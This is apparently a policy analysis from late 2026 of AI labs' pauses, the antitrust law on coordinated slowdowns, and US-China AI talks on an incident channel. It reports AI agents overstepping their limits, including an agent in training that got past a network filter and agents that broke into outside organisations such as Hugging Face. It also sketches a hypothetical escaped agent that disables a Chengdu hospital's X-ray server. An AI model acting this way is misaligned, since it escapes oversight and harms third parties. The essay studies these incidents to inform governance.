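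| OpenAI, late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | As above |

Each pause followed trouble with the company's own systems. The cause of OpenAI's September pause is slightly less certain than it looks in the table, because the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In August the company had another reason for caution, since it could not rule out that its next model had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI defines as "critical".

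Neither company publicly made any of these pauses conditional on a rival's. Both they and their competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pause, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. A developer whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits, angry customers and possible regulation, so it has reason to pause and fix the problem even without coordinating with competitors.

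On 30 November Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which the model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted this one and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

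A six-week delay is a setback, but a small one. At the four-month doubling time that Felstead cites from METR, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow by about 27% in that time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the old starting date or the new one. It also points out that the company's 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. An embedded evaluator who could confirm the dates would make the delay a much more convincing signal.

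Withholding a finished model is another form of restraint, but it does less to slow a race. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay limited misuse by outsiders, but a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which is the kind of acceleration the July letter was about. Anthropic has now promised that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies.

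### What competition law allows

Competition law treats agreements between rivals to delay their products as suspect, whatever the motive. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause might count as a limit on output.

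Felstead tests this on the most developed proposal, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how binding the developers' commitments are.

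| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High | A court could see an agreement to limit output |
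| A law requires developers to stop at a specified danger | Very low | Developers are obeying the law rather than one another |

Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties make a joint pause dependable, but they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A safety defence might not help, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

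Sharing safety information usually carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. They distinguished this information from information about prices, output and business plans. By the same reasoning, one developer can probably tell another that a certain jailbreak works, but should not offer to hold back its next model until March if the other does the same.

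A European case about cars shows a similar boundary. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tank. Common safety tests for AI resemble this permitted cooperation, while an agreed ceiling on progress looks more like the exhaust deal. But the carmakers' deal meant dirtier air, whereas a pause in AI development is supposed to protect the public.

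Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination they permit. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead reports that they have since opened a joint public inquiry, and that several submissions asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. The agencies had not published new guidelines when he wrote in June 2026. What the regulators permit directly affects Amodei's plan because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to set standards together while legislators are still working.

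### For and against a slowdown

Amodei's case depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that period were too weak to show how dangerous agents behave. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American rush could provoke the race that the US government fears.

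Opponents reply that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of about seven months. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make American developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. If every wait delayed progress by its full length and China kept going, the third or fourth would use up a seven-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because developers could continue other work during each wait.

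Amodei accepts part of this objection. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" and wants export controls on chips to keep China behind while American companies take more care. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI. This position may make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington, but it gives Beijing little reason to join one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global governance. The article is not a formal government position, and Beijing has favoured international cooperation through the UN since 2023.

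Trump also rejected a slowdown that September, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Even so, his administration has delayed individual models. Nolan reports that after its June order against two Anthropic models, the administration forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it. These orders probably restrained releases more than anything the companies had said to one another. But officials imposed them case by case, with few published rules, so no developer could count on its rivals facing the same limits.

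Others suspect that a slowdown would protect the largest companies. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complicated rules but a ten-person start-up cannot. A post from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, replies that the company's preferred rules would slow only the very best models, not those catching up. This is a fair answer to the worry about start-ups, but if only the leader slows down, the others draw level, and in the race models, close contests were mostly more dangerous. The limit would have to apply to each newcomer as soon as it reached the frontier.

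In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position between the two camps. They warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits, but they favour preparing now for a possible slowdown through steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. That preparation includes deciding how a slowdown would end. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. For AI, he recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

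### Joint restraint or separate reactions

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in August may well have overlapped, but this is weak evidence of coordination. Both companies had been training agents to hack and had discovered that their agents had broken into real organisations, so each could have decided to pause without consulting the other.

In coordinated restraint, by contrast, a developer would stop because a rival had stopped or promised to, even though its own systems had shown no fault. It would have announced that condition beforehand, and someone outside the company could confirm that the developer had kept to it. The two companies would also restart on terms that both knew. Anthropic's November delay fits only the first part of this description, since the company reported no incident but did not tie the delay to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators was an open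 response to Anthropic's, but admitting evaluators does not in itself slow either company down.

Communication can also change a rival's behaviour without any agreement. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. If the break-in contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, OpenAI's disclosure made a competitor more careful. Competition law doesn't prevent this, because each company reads about the accident and decides for itself how to respond. Researchers could check whether developers tighten their tests after a rival's accident and before having one of their own.

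The clearest sign of joint restraint would be a developer holding back a finished model while a rival made repairs, despite having had no recent accident of its own. Developers had an opportunity to do this in late September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI's latest pause was public. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after the pause had been reported, although it restricted access to the model at first.

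## Talks between the United States and China

American developers that discussed slowing down in 2026 had no way to include their Chinese rivals, so any understanding that covers both countries' developers depends on the two governments. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in May 2024 and did not hold more until September 2026.

### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Security officials and diplomats from both countries held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their companies. Each side published its own account, and the two countries held no second round while Biden was president.

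The only written result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, so the statement did not require it to change its policy. China had never publicly made the same commitment, which is the best reason to count the statement as progress. Neither government offered a way to verify compliance, and outsiders can't see how much a commander relies on software that recommends a strike.

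Donald Trump took office two months later, and official talks on AI lapsed. His visit to Beijing in May 2026 mainly produced trade and investment arrangements, but according to The Straits Times, that summit and the one in September together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

Talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China did not at first say whether it accepted. Within six days, both governments had announced an incident channel. This was very fast for diplomacy, which probably explains why they settled so few details.

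China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials already meet often, so this arrangement gives them regular occasions to discuss AI. But a tariff dispute could end the AI talks along with the trade talks, much as the regular cyber meetings lapsed after the 2015 pledge on hacking. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, have economic portfolios and do not run laboratories, hospital networks or armies.

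The governments published their texts on 25 and 26 September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the AI clauses as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
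| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Who answers | Not stated | Not stated |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| What each side must disclose | Not stated | Not stated |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the usual term. The Trump administration uses the new term for all AI. To most people, though, "super intelligence" suggests something far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the term did not cover an ordinary AI agent. A one-sentence definition would rule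 out that argument.

At the same summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the working groups mattered because they could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) has the fullest quotations. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human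 control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, but the public evidence for it is weaker because it rests on one American official's description, whereas both governments put the Lima statement in writing. Bessent also described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem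 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", though he had been reluctant to add any in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month, so the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was apparently not the promised exchange. Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th by early December. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the exchange.

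Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, but there is no public sign that it has since opened or carried a message. The leaders have another opportunity at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026).

### A hospital break-in

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. They would have to settle a lot first, as a hypothetical case shows.

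Suppose a company in California is testing an agent's hacking skills late one Friday, and a fault in the test lets the agent reach the internet. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is Saturday afternoon, and overloads the server that stores X-rays. Doctors in the emergency department can't see their patients' scans. The hospital's engineers trace the traffic to an American data centre, but they can't tell whether it comes from an escaped agent or an American attack.

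| Step | What a rule would have to settle |
|---|---|
| The company discovers what its agent has done | Whether it must tell the US government, and how soon |
| American officials assess the report | Whether entering the network is enough to count, or only harm |
| Washington sends a warning | Which office sends it, and who in Beijing may reply |
| Officials write the message | Which technical details they must include |
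| The company stops the agent | How Beijing can confirm that it has stopped |
| Beijing chooses its response | How long it waits before retaliating or accusing anyone in public |
| The hospital recovers | Whether China may use what it learned in court or to justify sanctions |

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first need to make its main AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two countries' existing reporting deadlines differ widely. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. If an American model caused a serious cybersecurity incident at a Chinese hospital, Beijing could therefore hear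 from the hospital long before Washington heard from the developer, and China might use the channel to ask about the incident before the United States had sent a warning.

The company may also not know what its agent has done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. For the first week, there would have been nothing to report through an incident channel, though the victim's government could have used it to ask about the attack.

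Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources. That would bring a warning while the damage was still small, but it could produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's threshold of serious harm would produce fewer messages, but the one about Chengdu would arrive after the scans had disappeared. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks, but in the first hours nobody knows which has happened. The governments could use both thresholds, sending a short technical notice for any unauthorised entry into a hospital, power grid or similar system, and holding a call between senior officials once people are in danger.

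The rules would also have to say which country is responsible for sending the warning. If a criminal in a third country downloaded an open Chinese model and used it to attack a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese developer couldn't see the agent and the Chinese government might know nothing about it. A duty to warn that fell only on the developer's country would not cover this case. The two governments could instead promise to help each other trace the operator, whoever built the model.

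Triolo thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps in an existing safety institute. If the X-ray server failed at 2 a.m. in Washington, the person on duty would need permission to confirm receipt and exchange basic facts before any minister had taken a position, since Chinese officers may have lacked that permission when they left American calls unanswered in 2001. Sisson would have any incident that affected nuclear command systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

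The content of the message is harder to agree on. To protect other hospitals, Chinese engineers would need to know which software flaw the agent used, but Chinese government hackers could use the same flaw against American hospitals. Washington might tell the software's maker first and give Beijing only the agent's network addresses and the passwords it stole. This would help the Chengdu hospital without fully explaining the attack. Triolo warns that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

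Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack would probably call it an accident too, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Suppose that Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and that an innocent government would always say it was an accident while a guilty one would say so 90% of the time. After hearing the claim, Beijing should still put the chance of an attack at about 47%. Now suppose that Washington also hands over the agent's complete logs and lets Chinese engineers confirm that it has stopped. If an innocent government would do this 80% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the governments should agree in advance on what evidence accompanies a warning. Sharing the logs would also make the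 warning more credible because Washington would be giving up information about how the agent works.

### Unofficial talks

Two unofficial dialogues kept Chinese and American specialists in contact while official talks had lapsed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought senior scientists together four times between October 2023 and July 2025, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from China.

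Each meeting ended with a public statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed limits on AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they recommended that national safety authorities register models, exchange incident reports and plan together for emergencies. In Shanghai, they asked developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

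The other dialogue began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early sessions. Retired officers, former officials and academics discussed which targets should be off limits to AI weapons and how closely humans should supervise such weapons. They also worked on a joint glossary of AI terms, which is useful preparation for governments that don't agree on terminology.

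Some of these ideas later appeared in official positions. The Venice statement called for incident reporting two years before the governments announced their channel, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group discussed human supervision of weapons long before the Lima and Shenzhen meetings. Some participants also advise their governments, including Xue Lan, who has chaired a Chinese national committee of experts on AI governance. The ideas could therefore have reached officials, but this does not show that officials used them. OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026 are a more immediate explanation for the incident channel, and hotlines were already a familiar tool. Historians could trace how Soviet officials learned to distrust missile defences only after participants had told their stories and archives had opened. Comparable accounts and archives do not yet exist for AI.

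At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Chinese experts rejected the slowdown that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had been urging but favoured cooperation with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came first and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Triolo thinks the channel needs compulsory reporting at each end, so the experts' position leaves room for the channel but very little for an agreement on the pace of development.

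### Chips and the race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. American rules already limited which advanced chips Chinese companies could buy. The new rules were meant to stop those companies from using such chips remotely through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had excluded chip controls from the September talks too, Stanciuc reported, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

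Leaving chips out protects the AI dialogue from the most bitter dispute between the two countries. It also removes the concession that China wants most, so American negotiators have less to offer in return for inspections or a delay. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his Treasury helped draft the new curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the American side treats safety and rivalry separately. Four days before the new curbs, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused Washington of urging cooperation while restricting exports.

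The chip rules are good evidence that the talks have not ended the competition, but weaker evidence about safety, because a government can try to slow its rival without cutting its own safety work. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader's safety level is its visible lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a level of 0.6. If export controls widened the lead to 0.4 and changed nothing else, safety would rise to 0.8. If they also raised enmity to 0.8, safety would instead fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%. In this model, chip controls make AI safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

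The dialogue survived the new restrictions, at least at first. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump and spoke of cooperation on AI. By contrast, in 2023 Beijing refused even a telephone call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The change is mildly encouraging, though Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts believe Beijing sees Trump as a restraint on officials who want tougher measures.

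Neither government has promised to delay a model, limit computing power or admit the other's inspectors. The American case for racing has hardly changed. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to remain at the frontier. Trump repeated on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this expects a single decisive prize, the condition under which repeated contact had the least effect in the race models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

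### Fewer misunderstandings or false comfort

Supporters of the talks don't expect them to end this rivalry. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow, but he still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Two governments that compete over chips can both want to avoid starting a conflict by mistaking an escaped agent for a weapon. The Chengdu case supports this view, because neither country would have gained from retaliating.

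The opposite worry is that China would learn more than it shared. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Describing how to run a fair test reveals little, but sharing the results would reveal capabilities, and that knowledge can make a close race worse. Officials could reduce this risk by exchanging procedures and keeping scores private. Abiri would go further and include in the talks what developers must do before they release a system. A testing requirement would be easier to verify than a general promise of human control, and it would not have to reveal the results.

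False reassurance is harder to prevent. A government that has a hotline and a pledge of human control may assume that it will hear about a dangerous accident, even though the two sides have not agreed what they must report. Soviet scientists used friendly contact to spread a false explanation of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and an AI channel could be used the same way. Governments therefore have reason to test the channel with drills and ask for technical evidence, but little reason to do without it, since they would then have to rely on rumours and their own intelligence services. TechRadar points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, so for now the understanding deserves much less trust than a tested hotline would.

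The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects them to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January. The Geneva talks did not outlast the president who began them. Duty officers would be more likely to keep answering after a change of government if they had already practised together and their written instructions did not name either leader.
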